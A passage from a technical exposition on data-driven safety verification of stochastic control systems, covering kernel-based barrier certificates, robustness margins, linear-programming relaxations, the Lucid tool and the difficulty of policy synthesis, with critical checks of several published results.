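The earlier example, x⁺ = 0.5x + w with B(x) = x²/0.81, is small enough to do by hand. Take the kernel k(x, x′) = 2^(−4(x − x′)²), a squared exponential with σ_f = 1 and ℓ ≈ 0.42 that falls to one half at a distance of 0.5. Suppose there are two observations, one from 0 to 0.05 and one from 0.5 to 0.30, and let Nλ = 0.1. Then K + NλI has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and its determinant is 0.96. With k₁ = k(x, 0) and k₂ = k(x, 0.5), the weights are

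w₁ = (1.1k₁ − 0.5k₂)/0.96 and w₂ = (1.1k₂ − 0.5k₁)/0.96.

At x = 0.25, halfway between the samples, k₁ and k₂ are both 0.841, so both weights are 0.526. The values of B at the two successors are 0.0031 and 0.1111, so the estimated average is 0.526 × (0.0031 + 0.1111) ≈ 0.060.

| x | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of weights | Estimated average of B | True average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.052 | 0.938 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
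| 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 1.051 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.938 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| −0.8 | 0.190 | −0.078 | 0.112 | −0.008 | 0.210 |

Near the samples, the estimate is reasonable given only two observations. However, the weights do not sum to one, and at −0.8 one of them is negative, which leads the method to estimate a negative average for a function that is never negative.

### A margin for the error

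To obtain a proof, Schön and colleagues require the drift condition to hold for every embedding close to the estimate μ̂. They measure closeness in a space G. Like μ, each member of G maps every state x to a function in the space of k₊, and the norm of G again measures complexity. The ambiguity set contains every member of G within a distance ε, the ambiguity radius, of μ̂. They assume that the true μ belongs to G and that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the draw of the data, it lies in the ambiguity set.

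The robust drift condition for a given policy is

w(x)ᵀB(X⁺) − B(x) ≤ c − εB̄κ for every state x.

Here B(X⁺) is the column of values of B at the observed successors, B̄ is any upper bound on ‖B‖, and κ = √k(x, x), which equals σ_f for the squared exponential kernel. The margin εB̄κ covers the error of the estimate, for the following reasons:

1. The true average is ⟨B, μ(x)⟩ = ⟨B, μ̂(x)⟩ + ⟨B, μ(x) − μ̂(x)⟩, and the first term on the right is w(x)ᵀB(X⁺).
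2. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the second term is at most B̄‖μ(x) − μ̂(x)‖.
3. Write F = μ − μ̂. The space G has its own reproducing property, ⟨F(x), h⟩ = ⟨F, k(x, ·)h⟩ for any h in the space of k₊, where the right-hand inner product is the one in G. The norm of k(x, ·)h in G is κ‖h‖. Setting h = F(x) gives ‖F(x)‖² ≤ ‖F‖κ‖F(x)‖, and so ‖F(x)‖ ≤ κ‖F‖.
4. If μ is in the ambiguity set, ‖F‖ ≤ ε. The second term is then at most εB̄κ.

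The true drift is therefore at most c at every state, and the bound 1 − (η + cT) follows as before, now with confidence 1 − ρ.

This argument avoids the weakness in the scenario method's averaging step, because the event "μ is in the ambiguity set" covers all states and all functions with norm up to B̄ at once. One can therefore choose B after seeing the data. However, the ambiguity set also contains members that no system could produce, and a certificate has to hold for them too. The estimate μ̂ from the two observations is one such member, since it assigns a negative average to a non-negative function.

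### Does the system belong to the function space?

The proof requires μ to lie in G, because otherwise its distance from μ̂ in the norm of G is infinite and no ε is valid. Schön and colleagues describe this assumption as imposing minimal structural constraints, because G is dense in a much larger space of functions. Density means that a member of G can approximate almost any system as closely as desired, on average over the states, but it does not guarantee that μ itself lies in G.

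Even very simple systems can fail this test. In the system x⁺ = w, the next state is noise that does not depend on the present state. Its embedding is the same for every x, so the average of any B is a constant function of x. But the conference paper notes that the space of the squared exponential kernel contains no polynomials, and this includes non-zero constants. With that kernel for present states, the system therefore lies outside G. The estimator may still work well for it in practice, but the theorem doesn't apply.

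The same fact affects the conference paper, which searches for polynomial certificates and uses a squared exponential kernel for next states. A polynomial B has an infinite norm in that kernel's space, so the margin εB̄κ would also be infinite. The paper therefore replaces the polynomial with a close approximation of finite norm, fitted by Gaussian process regression, and tightens the conditions to allow for the difference. A problem with the dynamics remains. The paper uses a polynomial kernel for present states, so its assumption that μ lies in G holds only if the average of every bump k₊ is a polynomial in x. The assumption fails in the paper's own case study, a car with Gaussian noise, because that average is itself a bump in the car's position.

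Checking the assumption one certificate at a time would not be enough either. Li and colleagues point out that μ can lie outside G even when the average of every function in the space of k₊ lies in the space of k.

*Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2021) proves uniform convergence rates for the case where μ lies outside the chosen space, and Li and colleagues obtain optimal rates under weaker conditions. These results are reassuring about the estimator, but they measure its error in other norms, so they do not supply the ε that the safety proof uses. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) acknowledge in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if the kernel is not expressive enough, the guarantee holds for the best approximation of the dynamics within the space. An engineer needs the guarantee to hold for the machine itself, which this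 does not ensure.

The tool of Casablanca and colleagues can select the kernel's lengthscale and amplitude, as well as λ, automatically, for example by maximising the likelihood of the data. If the same data then produce the certificate, G depends on the sample, and a confidence statement that assumes a kernel fixed in advance no longer applies to the result. Tuning on a separate set of transitions would avoid this problem.

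### Far from the data

As x moves away from all the samples, every entry of k(x) shrinks to zero. The eigenvalues of K + NλI are at least Nλ, so the weights satisfy

|w(x)| ≤ |k(x)|/(Nλ),

and they shrink to zero as well. The estimated average of B then tends to zero whatever the system does there, and the robust drift condition approaches

B(x) ≥ εB̄κ − c.

With ε = 0, every non-negative function satisfies this condition, even when c = 0, so the estimated condition is easiest to meet where the data are least informative.

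Suppose the two-observation example has a patch of ice at −0.8 that always moves the state to −1. The true drift there is B(−1) − B(−0.8) ≈ +0.44. No observation comes from the patch, so the estimated drift is still −0.80, and without a margin the search would treat this dangerous state as one of the safest.

Only ε protects against this, and a valid ε cannot be small when the data have a gap. By step 3 of the proof, the error at any state is at most κε. Without the ice, and with the same kernel for next states, the norm of μ(−0.8) is 0.97 and the norm of the estimate μ̂(−0.8) is 0.13, so the two are at least 0.84 apart. Since κ = 1, no ε below 0.84 is valid for these two observations.

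In any dimension, a small valid ε requires samples within a few lengthscales of every state. The number of samples needed therefore still grows exponentially with the dimension, which is what made the scenario approach impractical. A longer lengthscale reduces the number needed, but it also restricts the space to smoother functions, so fewer systems satisfy the assumption.

### Where the data and ε come from

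Schön and colleagues call access to independent, uniformly distributed samples a strong assumption, and suggest that it could be relaxed for data recorded along a trajectory by replacing N with a smaller effective sample size. They leave the inequalities needed for this to other work. Majumdar and colleagues, whose method learns a policy and a certificate together, draw transitions at random from a store filled during training and treat them as independent. Random selection doesn't remove the dependence between transitions from the same run or make the states uniformly distributed. A policy that learns to avoid danger will rarely visit states near the unsafe set, and the weights there will be small.

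The radius ε is even harder to choose. Schön and colleagues write that theoretical bounds on it exist but tend to be far too conservative, so users often set ε by hand or calibrate it by resampling the data. In their own experiments, Schön and colleagues set it by hand. In several published results, including the benchmarks of Casablanca and colleagues, ε is zero, so those certificates apply only to the estimated system. A hand-picked ε may well be large enough, but choosing it by hand does not establish the confidence 1 − ρ.

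Part of the difficulty is the norm in which ε has to hold. *Towards Optimal Sobolev Norm Rates for the Vector-Valued Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (Li, Meunier and Mollenhauer, 2023) derives error rates for a scale of norms, from L₂, which averages the squared error over the data distribution, to the norm of the function space. The average error can be tiny even when the error is large in a rarely sampled region, so the safety proof needs the function-space norm. A guaranteed rate of convergence in that norm requires the unknown μ to be smoother than membership in the space alone implies.

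Majumdar and colleagues do use a formula for ε. With a kernel of amplitude 1 and a permitted error probability ζ, it is

ε = √(1/N) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ))).

This bound comes from work on ordinary mean embeddings, where all N samples come from a single distribution. A conditional embedding involves a different distribution at each state, typically with at most one sample from each. The formula does not include λ, the lengthscale, the dimension or the positions of the samples. It would therefore give the same ε if all the data came from one half of the domain, although a valid ε would then have to be close to 1.

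Majumdar and colleagues also make an arithmetic slip. For ζ = 10⁻⁵, they use the factor 1 + √10, which is correct only with a base-10 logarithm. With N = 2,000, this factor gives ε ≈ 0.093, whereas the natural logarithm gives 0.130. By the formula, a radius of 0.093 corresponds to a confidence of about 99.3%, not 99.999%.

### The price of robustness

Suppose that the weights formed a true average at every state, so that they were non-negative and summed to one, and that all observed successors lay inside the domain. Let m be the smallest value of B on the domain, and consider the state where B takes that value. A true average of B over the successors cannot be below m, so the left side of the robust drift condition is at least m − m = 0. The right side must then be at least zero too, which means

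c ≥ εB̄κ.

Over T steps, robustness would therefore cost at least TεB̄κ of the safety bound, however good the certificate.

This penalty has a lower bound that does not depend on the shape of B. A certificate is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and a function's value at x never exceeds its norm times the square root of k₊(x, x). If both kernels have amplitude 1, then B̄ ≥ 1 and the penalty is at least Tε, so a useful bound over 1,000 steps requires ε below 0.001.

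Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless report a safety probability of at least 97.2% for an inverted pendulum, with a horizon of 1,000 steps and N = 2,000. With ε ≈ 0.093, the calculation above would give a penalty of at least 93, and any penalty above 1 leaves no guarantee. The weights may depart from a true average. More directly, the paper's printed formula for c takes the minimum over states, although the drift condition has to hold at the worst state. If the computation follows that formula, the 97.2% is not a valid bound.

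The same check applies to the results of Schön and colleagues. Their two-dimensional benchmark uses ε = 0.001, B̄ = 7 and κ = 1, so the margin is 0.007 per step. The better of their two certificates has c = 0.047, which is consistent with the inequality. In the overtaking example, the largest radius is ε = 0.021, with B̄ = 6.1 and κ = 7, so the margin is 0.897 per step, or about 4.5 over the five steps. Yet the certified safety probability is 5.07%, which requires c to be at most 0.19, below the per-step margin.

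So either the estimate is not a true average in this example, or some successors lie outside the domain, where the conditions on B do not apply. Successors outside the domain are a general problem, and Wu and colleagues note that earlier finite-time methods handle them by assuming that the system cannot leave the domain or by stopping the run when it does.

If the car does stay inside, the true average of B one step after the state where B is smallest is at least m. The robust condition requires the estimate of that average to be at most m + 0.19 − 0.897, so the estimate must be at least 0.7 too low, on a scale where 1 marks the unsafe set. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a valid ε of 0.021 allows errors of up to 0.897. But the certificate exists only because the estimate is so poor at that state. If more data made the estimate accurate and ε stayed at 0.021, no certificate could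 satisfy the condition with a c small enough to be useful.

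## Turning infinitely many constraints into a linear program

The kernel estimate gives the average next-step value of B at any state, so the remaining task is to find the best certificate. For a fixed policy, Schön and colleagues look for the function B and the numbers η and c that minimise

η + cT

subject to

- B(x) ≤ η for every x in X₀;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in X_u;
- w(x)ᵀB(X⁺) − B(x) ≤ c − εB̄κ for every state x;
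- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.

The certified safety probability is 1 − (η + cT), so the smallest objective gives the highest bound. Once B is a combination of finitely many chosen functions, the problem has finitely many unknowns but still one constraint for each state, which makes it a semi-infinite program.

Like the program in the scenario approach, this one is convex in its unknowns if the building blocks of B and the norm limit B̄ are fixed, although Schön and colleagues call it non-convex. It is difficult because the drift condition must hold at every state. Checking even one given B means finding the state where the estimated drift is largest. With 1,000 observations, the estimated average of B is a sum of 1,000 bumps, so the drift may have many local peaks. Checking another state here requires more computation but no new data. The methods below differ mainly in how they search over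 x.

### Sums of squares

If a polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, it can't be negative anywhere. The parabola from the running example, B(x) = x²/0.81 with η = 0.25/0.81 and c = 0.01/0.81, is simple enough to prove valid by hand this way:

- c − (E[B(x⁺) | x] − B(x)) = 0.75x²/0.81;
- B(x) − 1 = (x² − 0.81)/0.81;
- η − B(x) = (0.25 − x²)/0.81.

The right side of the first line is a square, so the drift condition holds at every state. In the second line, x² − 0.81 is non-negative exactly on the unsafe set, and in the third, 0.25 − x² is non-negative exactly on the initial set. B is also a square. We can therefore check these few identities instead of checking the conditions at infinitely many states.

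In general, the constant 1/0.81 in front of x² − 0.81 becomes another unknown polynomial, which must itself be a sum of squares. A computer can search for all these polynomials at once. Let v(x) be the list of all products of the state variables up to half the degree of a polynomial p. Then p is a sum of squares exactly when p(x) = v(x)ᵀSv(x) for some symmetric matrix S with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients on both sides gives linear equations, so the search becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that has good solvers.

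The method requires polynomials throughout. If f is a known polynomial and the moments of the noise are known, the average of B after one step is also a polynomial. A neural network policy generally makes f non-polynomial, even when the car's equations are polynomial. When the dynamics are unknown, *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates and Conditional Mean Embeddings* uses a polynomial kernel for present states, which makes the weights w(x) polynomials in x. The user guesses the norm limit B̄, solves the program, computes the norm of the fitted approximation to B, and may have to start again if that norm exceeds the limit. The method is also somewhat conservative, because some non-negative polynomials in two or more variables are not sums of squares.

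For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the matrix S has as many rows as there are ways to choose d/2 items from n + d/2. This number grows quickly because the degree in the drift condition is the degree of B times the degree of f. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) tests a car with four state variables and known equations of degree 4. Raising the certificate's degree from 4 to 6 increased the maximum number of rows from 495 to 1,820 and the computation time from about one minute to twelve.

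Mazouz and colleagues lower the degree by using a separate polynomial B_i for each number i of remaining steps. The drift condition becomes

E[B_{i−1}(x⁺) | x] ≤ B_i(x) + β_i,

and the failure probability is at most the largest value of B_T on the initial set plus the sum of all the β_i. The program remains convex. In a one-dimensional example, they use polynomials of degree 4 where a single certificate had degree 30.

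However, their results need checking. For an oscillator in a box from −7 to 7 in both variables, they report a bound of 0.99 over 15 steps for all starting states with both variables between −5 and 5. The noise is small, yet the printed equations move (5, 5) out of the box in one step, to about (5.5, −7.5). Either the printed benchmark or the certificate must be wrong.

Convex duality can also remove the words "for every x", but only when finding the worst x is a convex problem. This requires B to be convex for the condition B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set, and concave for the condition B ≤ η on the initial set. Schön and colleagues point out that B can meet both requirements only if it is linear. A linear B would be useless in the running example, because if it is at least 1 at both ends of the interval, it is at least 1 everywhere in between.

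### Proposing and checking

Another approach, called counterexample-guided synthesis, is to keep only a few constraints, solve the small problem, and look for a state where the solution violates one of the omitted constraints.

Suppose that in the running example B has the form bx² and T = 5. We start by imposing the initial condition only at x = 0.3, the unsafe condition only at x = 1 and the drift condition only at x = 0.5. The best solution is b = 1, η = 0.09 and c = 0, which appears to prove a safety probability of 91%. A checker then finds three violations. At x = 0.5, which is in the initial set, B is 0.25, above the limit of 0.09. At x = 0.9, which is unsafe, B is 0.81, below the required 1. At x = 0, the drift is 0.01, above the limit of zero. If we add these three states and solve again, we get b = 1/0.81, η ≈ 0.309 and c ≈ 0.0123. This is the 63% certificate, and no state violates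 it. The loop must run until the check succeeds, because bounds from earlier rounds, such as the 91% here, are not proved.

The checker has to cover all states, so random testing is not enough. Many tools use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas. One such solver, dReal, can handle exponentials and trigonometric functions. It computes bounds on a formula's value over a box of states, discards the box if the bounds rule out a violation, and otherwise splits the box and repeats the check on each part. Fossil, a tool that runs such a loop, requires a model of the system and accepts only systems without noise, according to Casablanca and colleagues.

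Kernel estimates are difficult for this kind of solver. The estimated average is a sum of bumps with positive and negative coefficients, which may largely cancel, but bounds calculated for each bump separately miss the cancellation. The bounds on the sum are therefore loose until the boxes are tiny. Schön and colleagues add that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of nonlinear terms the solver has to track.

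### Branch-and-bound and coverings

Branch-and-bound optimisers also split the domain into boxes. In each box, they replace the difficult function with a simpler convex one that bounds it, which gives bounds on the worst violation in that box. They discard boxes that cannot contain the worst state and split the others. They find the size of the worst violation, within a tolerance, as well as whether there is one. The running time is exponential in the worst case but can typically be much shorter.

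Schön and colleagues tried dReal and three such optimisers, BARON, SCIP and MAiNGO, with the squared exponential kernel. None produced a result in a reasonable time for a minimal example with all the constraints. This is discouraging, particularly because MAiNGO has special bounds for common kernel functions. However, the paper doesn't give the time limit or the size of the example, and it says the test was on the whole program. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that checking a finished candidate is usually easier than finding one, so the failure doesn't rule out propose-and-check loops.

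A covering avoids the repeated splitting by using the same fine grid everywhere and a bound on how much the constraint can change between grid points. In the running example, the slope of the parabola's drift expression reaches 1.85 at x = 1. If neighbouring grid points are s apart, the drift can exceed its values on the grid by at most 1.85 × s/2. Keeping this below 0.001 requires about 1,850 points on the interval from −1 to 1. With three state variables, the same spacing would require more than six billion points.

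Much of this work is unnecessary. At x = 1, the drift is about −0.91, so a coarse grid would be enough there. Unlike a uniform covering, branch-and-bound can take advantage of this. But a covering turns the search for B into an ordinary finite problem that is known in advance, so it needs no loop.

### One value per cell

A piecewise-constant certificate B also divides the state space into cells, but it has a single value b_i on each cell i. The average of B after one step from x is the sum of p_j(x)b_j over all cells j, where p_j(x) is the probability of landing in cell j. This probability varies with where x is in cell i, so the method uses a lower limit l_ij and an upper limit u_ij on it.

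The drift condition must hold for the worst probabilities within these limits. For each cell i, the largest possible value of Σ p_j b_j, with the p_j summing to one, must not exceed b_i + c. Finding this largest value is a linear program in the p_j. By linear programming duality, it equals the smallest value of

ν + Σ (u_ij s_j − l_ij r_j)

over numbers ν, s_j ≥ 0 and r_j ≥ 0 that satisfy ν + s_j − r_j = b_j for every j. To prove the drift condition for cell i, it is enough to find one such set of numbers for which the expression is at most b_i + c. They can simply become additional unknowns, one set for each cell, and the whole search is then a single linear program. With k cells, this adds about 2k² unknowns.

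Such certificates can give better bounds than any of the powers of x, as the running example shows. Let B be 0 where |x| < 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. Then η = 0, and c is the highest probability of entering the unsafe set in one step. From just below 0.9, the next state is on average 0.45, so the noise would have to exceed 4.5 standard deviations to reach the unsafe set. This gives c ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and a bound of 99.998% over five steps. Giving the states with |x| between 0.5 and 0.9 their own cell reduces the certified failure probability from 17 to about 0.15 in a million.

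*Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) develops three ways to compute these certificates: a dual linear program, a counterexample loop that uses linear programming solvers, and gradient descent. They differ in how well they scale and how much tuning they need. The resulting bounds approach the optimum asymptotically. The thesis also connects these certificates to interval Markov decision processes, which are finite models whose transition probabilities are known only to within an interval. As with other grids, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 cells per variable, three variables give 8,000 cells and six give 64 million.

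This approach does not combine directly with the kernel margin. A function that jumps between cells has infinite norm in the space of the squared exponential kernel, so the margin εB̄κ would be infinite too. The limits on the transition probabilities have to come from a model or from a different kind of estimate.

### Certificates made of waves

Schön and colleagues obtain a linear program by building B from sines and cosines. For one state variable, such a function has the form

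B(x) = α₀ + Σ (α_j cos(jω₀x) + β_j sin(jω₀x)),

where the index j runs from 1 to a highest value f. With several variables, each wave has one index per variable. If there are M waves, each with a sine and a cosine, B has 2M + 1 coefficients.

The choice of waves follows from the kernel. The squared exponential kernel is itself a mixture of infinitely many cosines, whose frequencies follow a Gaussian distribution. A longer lengthscale makes this distribution narrower, so the mixture contains fewer rapid waves. The method keeps the frequencies within three standard deviations of zero, which in one dimension carry 99.73% of the weight, and divides them into equal bands with one frequency for each band. It then collects the waves, scaled according to the weight of their bands, in a list φ(x), and writes

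B(x) = φ(x)ᵀb.

A finite vector b now represents the unknown function B. With the scaled waves, the product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is a truncated version of the kernel, and the Euclidean length of b is the norm of B in the truncated kernel's space.

The truncated kernel has to replace k₊ from the start, because a sum of waves has infinite norm in the space of the original squared exponential kernel. Functions in that space decay to zero at infinity, which neither sums of waves nor polynomials do.

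In their benchmark with two state variables, Schön and colleagues use 6² − 1 = 35 waves, which gives 71 coefficients. Having 35 waves implies indices from 0 to 5 in each variable, although the paper gives the highest frequency as 6. Because the indices are never negative, the collection includes a wave along one diagonal of the plane but not the matching wave along the other. A complete collection up to index 5 would need 60 waves. Leaving some out doesn't invalidate a certificate, but it restricts the shapes B can take.

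### Compressing the dynamics into a matrix

The estimated average of B after one step, w(x)ᵀB(X⁺), is already linear in b. As a function of x, however, it is a sum of kernel bumps and not of waves. The method approximates it by

w(x)ᵀB(X⁺) ≈ φ(x)ᵀHb,

where H is a square matrix with 2M + 1 rows. Each column of H describes what one wave becomes, on average, after one step.

If we knew the equation of the running example, x⁺ = 0.5x + w, we could calculate this exactly. For the wave cos(πx), the average over the noise is

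E[cos(πx⁺) | x] ≈ 0.95 cos(πx/2).

The noise slightly reduces the wave's amplitude, and the factor 0.5 doubles its wavelength. If the collection contains cos(πx/2), this column of H is exact. But cos(πx/2) turns into a multiple of cos(πx/4). If π/2 is the lowest frequency in the collection, the method has to approximate this slower wave using the waves in the collection. Schön and colleagues compare the approximation to a low-pass filter, which removes everything above the highest frequency in the collection.

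They calculate H with the fast Fourier transform, an efficient algorithm for splitting a sampled function into waves. This has to be done only once. With N observations, each evaluation of the kernel estimate takes a number of operations proportional to N², so it helps that later steps can use H instead. The constraints are now

- φ(x)ᵀb ≤ η for every x in X₀;
- φ(x)ᵀb ≥ 1 for every x in X_u;
- φ(x)ᵀ(Hb − b) ≤ c − εB̄κ for every state x;
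- φ(x)ᵀb ≥ 0 for every state x.

For each fixed x, the constraints are linear in b, η and c, except for the requirement that the norm of b be at most B̄. The user therefore chooses B̄ before solving and checks the norm of b afterwards.

### Covering the gaps between lattice points

The last step is to replace "every x" with a lattice of Qⁿ evenly spaced points. A sum of waves is well suited to this because, if its highest index is f, its values at 2f + 1 points per variable determine the whole function. Its value anywhere else is a weighted sum of its lattice values. The weights sum to one, but some may be negative, so the function can rise above its highest lattice value.

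Pfister and Bresler, in *Bounding Multivariate Trigonometric Polynomials* (2018), limit this overshoot. Wherever we evaluate the function, its absolute value is at most

C = (1 − 2f/Q)^(−n/2)

times its largest absolute value on the lattice. To apply this to B, let M̂ be its highest and m̂ its lowest lattice value, and subtract their midpoint. The shifted function is at most (M̂ − m̂)/2 in absolute value on the lattice, and therefore at most C times that everywhere. It follows that

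B(x) ≥ (M̂ + m̂)/2 − C(M̂ − m̂)/2 for every x.

To guarantee that B is never negative, it is enough to require

m̂ ≥ M̂(C − 1)/(C + 1).

This is a linear constraint if M̂ and m̂ become additional unknowns. The other conditions get similar margins.

For two state variables and f = 5, the smallest permitted lattice has Q = 11, and the factor is

C = (1 − 10/11)⁻¹ = 11.

The lowest lattice value must then be at least 83% of the highest. The highest is at least 1 because of the unsafe set, so η can't be below 0.83, and the certified safety probability can't exceed 17%, however safe the system is. With Q = 440, 40 times as many points per variable, C falls to about 1.02. The lowest value then need only be about 1% of the highest, but the lattice has 440² = 193,600 points.

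The margin on the drift condition weakens the safety guarantee more because it is added at every step. If the drift lies between −0.5 and 0 on the lattice and C ≈ 1.023, the program can guarantee only that the drift is below about 0.006 between the points. This lowers the guaranteed safety probability by about 3 percentage points over five steps and 58 over a hundred, so a lattice that is fine enough for a short horizon can be too coarse for a long one.

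With Q = 440, the final program for the two-dimensional benchmark has 81 unknowns and roughly a million inequalities. The unknowns are the 71 coefficients, η, c, and eight maximum or minimum values over parts of the lattice. Linear programming solvers can handle this size, and Schön and colleagues report that solving the program takes most of the total time.

### Constraints on part of the domain

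The formula for C applies to a whole period of the waves, but the safety conditions apply only to parts of it. B must be low on the initial set and high on the unsafe set, and even the full state space may be smaller than one period. Values outside a set still influence the function inside it through the weighted sum, so Schön and colleagues add a correction for the outside points.

Their printed formula for this correction is wrong. For example, a sum of waves in one variable with f = 2, sampled at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, can have the value −1 at 72° and 0 at the other four points. For the set from 144° to 216°, the highest and lowest lattice values inside and the highest outside are then all 0, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0 for the whole set. But the function's value at 180° is about 0.25. The formula fails because its derivation treats all the weights as positive, while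 the point at 72° has a negative weight at 180°, so its negative value raises the function there.

Using the absolute values of the weights would repair the argument but require a larger margin. The effect on the published certificates is probably small, because the weights decrease quickly with distance on a dense lattice. Schön and colleagues also enforce the conditions on sets enlarged by 2% or 3%, which keeps outside points further away. They suggest computing the correction with particle swarm optimisation, a search method that isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, so the correction would also need a proper bound.

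### What still grows with the dimension

Schön and colleagues acknowledge that the number of lattice points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that the fast Fourier transform only mitigates this. The number of waves in their experiments also grows exponentially because they always take every combination of indices, which gives 6² − 1 or 10² − 1 waves for two variables and 5³ − 1 for three. The table continues this pattern with indices from 0 to 5.

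| State variables | Coefficients of B | C at Q = 440 | Lattice points at Q = 440 | Lattice points needed for C ≈ 1.023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.012 | 440 | 223 |
| 2 | 71 | 1.023 | 193,600 | 193,600 |
| 3 | 431 | 1.035 | 85 million | 285 million |
| 4 | 2,591 | 1.047 | 37 billion | 586 billion |
| 6 | 93,311 | 1.071 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column grows faster because n also appears in the exponent of C, so a higher dimension needs a denser lattice for the same margin. A linear program with 7 × 10¹⁵ points is too large for a computer to store or solve.

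The lattice for the overtaking car was already a compromise, with only 70 points for each of the three state variables, or 343,000 in total. With indices up to 4, C is about 1.20, so the lowest value of B must be at least 9% of the highest. That requirement alone lowers the safety bound by about nine percentage points.

Using fewer waves would help in higher dimensions if the user knew which ones were important. The user could leave out combinations that contribute little, as image compression does, but Schön and colleagues leave choosing an optimal collection to future work.

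### Errors that the margin does not cover

The tightening accounts for the gaps between lattice points, but not for the difference between the kernel estimate and its compressed version φ(x)ᵀHb. If the compressed version is 0.01 too low at the state with the largest drift, the true c for the estimated system is 0.01 higher, and the bound over five steps is five percentage points too high. Schön and colleagues say they have not quantified this error. Yet they state that any solution of the linear program with a sufficiently short b satisfies the original semi-infinite program. That would be true only if the compression were exact or the tightening included its error.

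They argue that the error falls exponentially as the number of waves increases, citing Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007). That paper studies a different approximation, which uses random frequencies to reproduce the kernel. It shows that the probability of the error exceeding a fixed size falls exponentially. It does not give an exponential rate for the error in the estimated drift with a fixed grid of frequencies.

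This gap should be easier to close than the uncertainty about ε. Both the kernel estimate and its compressed version are known functions, so bounding their difference requires no further observations of the system. But the bound would have to hold at every state, and the kernel estimate is not a finite sum of waves, so the factor C does not apply to it. This step would need a covering or a branch-and-bound search.

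### The Lucid tool

Casablanca and colleagues turned the method into an open-source tool called Lucid, which they presented at AAAI in 2026. They describe it as the first tool to give quantified safety guarantees for unknown systems with noise. Lucid has a C++ core and a Python interface, and users can describe their problem in a configuration file, a script or a graphical interface.

Lucid's main inputs are the recorded states, their successors, the horizon, and the sets X, X₀ and X_u, which can be boxes, spheres or combinations of these. The user also sets the number of frequencies and the lattice density, and either sets the kernel parameters or lets Lucid tune them. Lucid builds the linear program and passes it to a solver, which can be Gurobi, ALGLIB or HiGHS. If the solver succeeds, Lucid returns B, η, c and the lower bound on the safety probability.

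For the running example, the published configuration uses six frequencies, including the constant, and 300 lattice points. This gives 11 coefficients and C ≈ 1.02. The linear program takes about a second to solve.

Lucid can also check a finished certificate with dReal if the user knows the dynamics. In the published example, the configuration gives the dynamics as x/2, without the noise. If dReal uses nothing else, it compares B(x) with B(x/2) rather than with the average of B over the possible next states, which a proper check requires. The parabola would pass such a check with c = 0 and appear to prove a safety probability of 69.1%, although the conditions support only 63.0%.

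When Lucid was published, it required measurements of the full state and accepted only closed-loop systems with a given policy. Casablanca and colleagues planned for later releases to synthesise safe policies as well.

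## Why leaving the policy open makes the problem harder

Adding synthesis to a tool like Lucid takes more than an extra column of data. The linear program for a fixed policy works because the average of two valid certificates is also valid, but the average may not be valid when the policy is open.

### Averaging two certificates

Fix a policy, and suppose that B₁ is a certificate for it with constants η₁ and c₁, and B₂ is another with constants η₂ and c₂. Let B = (B₁ + B₂)/2. On the initial set, B is at most (η₁ + η₂)/2. On the unsafe set, B is the average of two numbers that are both at least 1, so it is at least 1 too, and for the same reason it is nowhere negative. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

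E[B(x⁺) | x] − B(x) ≤ (c₁ + c₂)/2.

B is therefore also a certificate, and the safety probability it proves is the average of the probabilities proved by the other two. The same holds for any weighted average. B also satisfies the kernel method's limit on its norm, because the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms.

Fixing the policy makes the problem convex. A solver can improve a certificate in small steps until no small step helps, and the result is the best certificate there is.

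Suppose the policy is open, and a car at state S can pass an obstacle O on the left, which leads to state L, or on the right, which leads to state R. There is no noise, and a car that reaches L, R or O stays there. The table gives two possible certificates and their average.

| State | B₁ | B₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| O (unsafe) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

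B₁ and B₂ both satisfy the drift condition with c = 0, B₁ because the car can go left and B₂ because it can go right. Each proves a safety probability of 100% over any horizon. But their average rises from 0 to 0.5 whichever side the car takes, so it needs c = 0.5. It therefore proves a safety probability of only 50% over one step and gives no guarantee over two steps.

Here a simple certificate that equals 0 at both L and R avoids the problem. In a larger example, the left side might lead to a second obstacle. If a solver has started to build its certificate around going left, every small change may then make the bound worse, even though going right would give a much better one.

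If two certificates work with the same policy, their average works with that policy too. The control barrier certificates therefore form a collection of convex sets, one for each policy. In principle, we could solve the fixed-policy problem for every policy and keep the best result, but even with only 20 cells and five possible inputs in each, there are 5²⁰ policies, about 95 trillion.

### Dynamic programming with and without a choice

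Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, relate certificates to dynamic programming, which calculates the failure probability backwards from the end of the run. Let v_t(x) be the probability that a run in state x at step t is in the unsafe set at that step or enters it by step T. At step T, this is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps it is still 1 on the unsafe set, and at every safe state

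v_t(x) = E[v_{t+1}(x⁺) | x].

The exact safety probability from x is 1 − v₀(x). Calculating v_t at every state is usually too expensive, but a certificate gives an upper bound on it:

v_t(x) ≤ B(x) + (T − t)c.

This is true at step T, because B is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at least 0 elsewhere. If it is true at step t + 1, then at any safe state

v_t(x) ≤ E[B(x⁺) | x] + (T − t − 1)c ≤ B(x) + (T − t)c.

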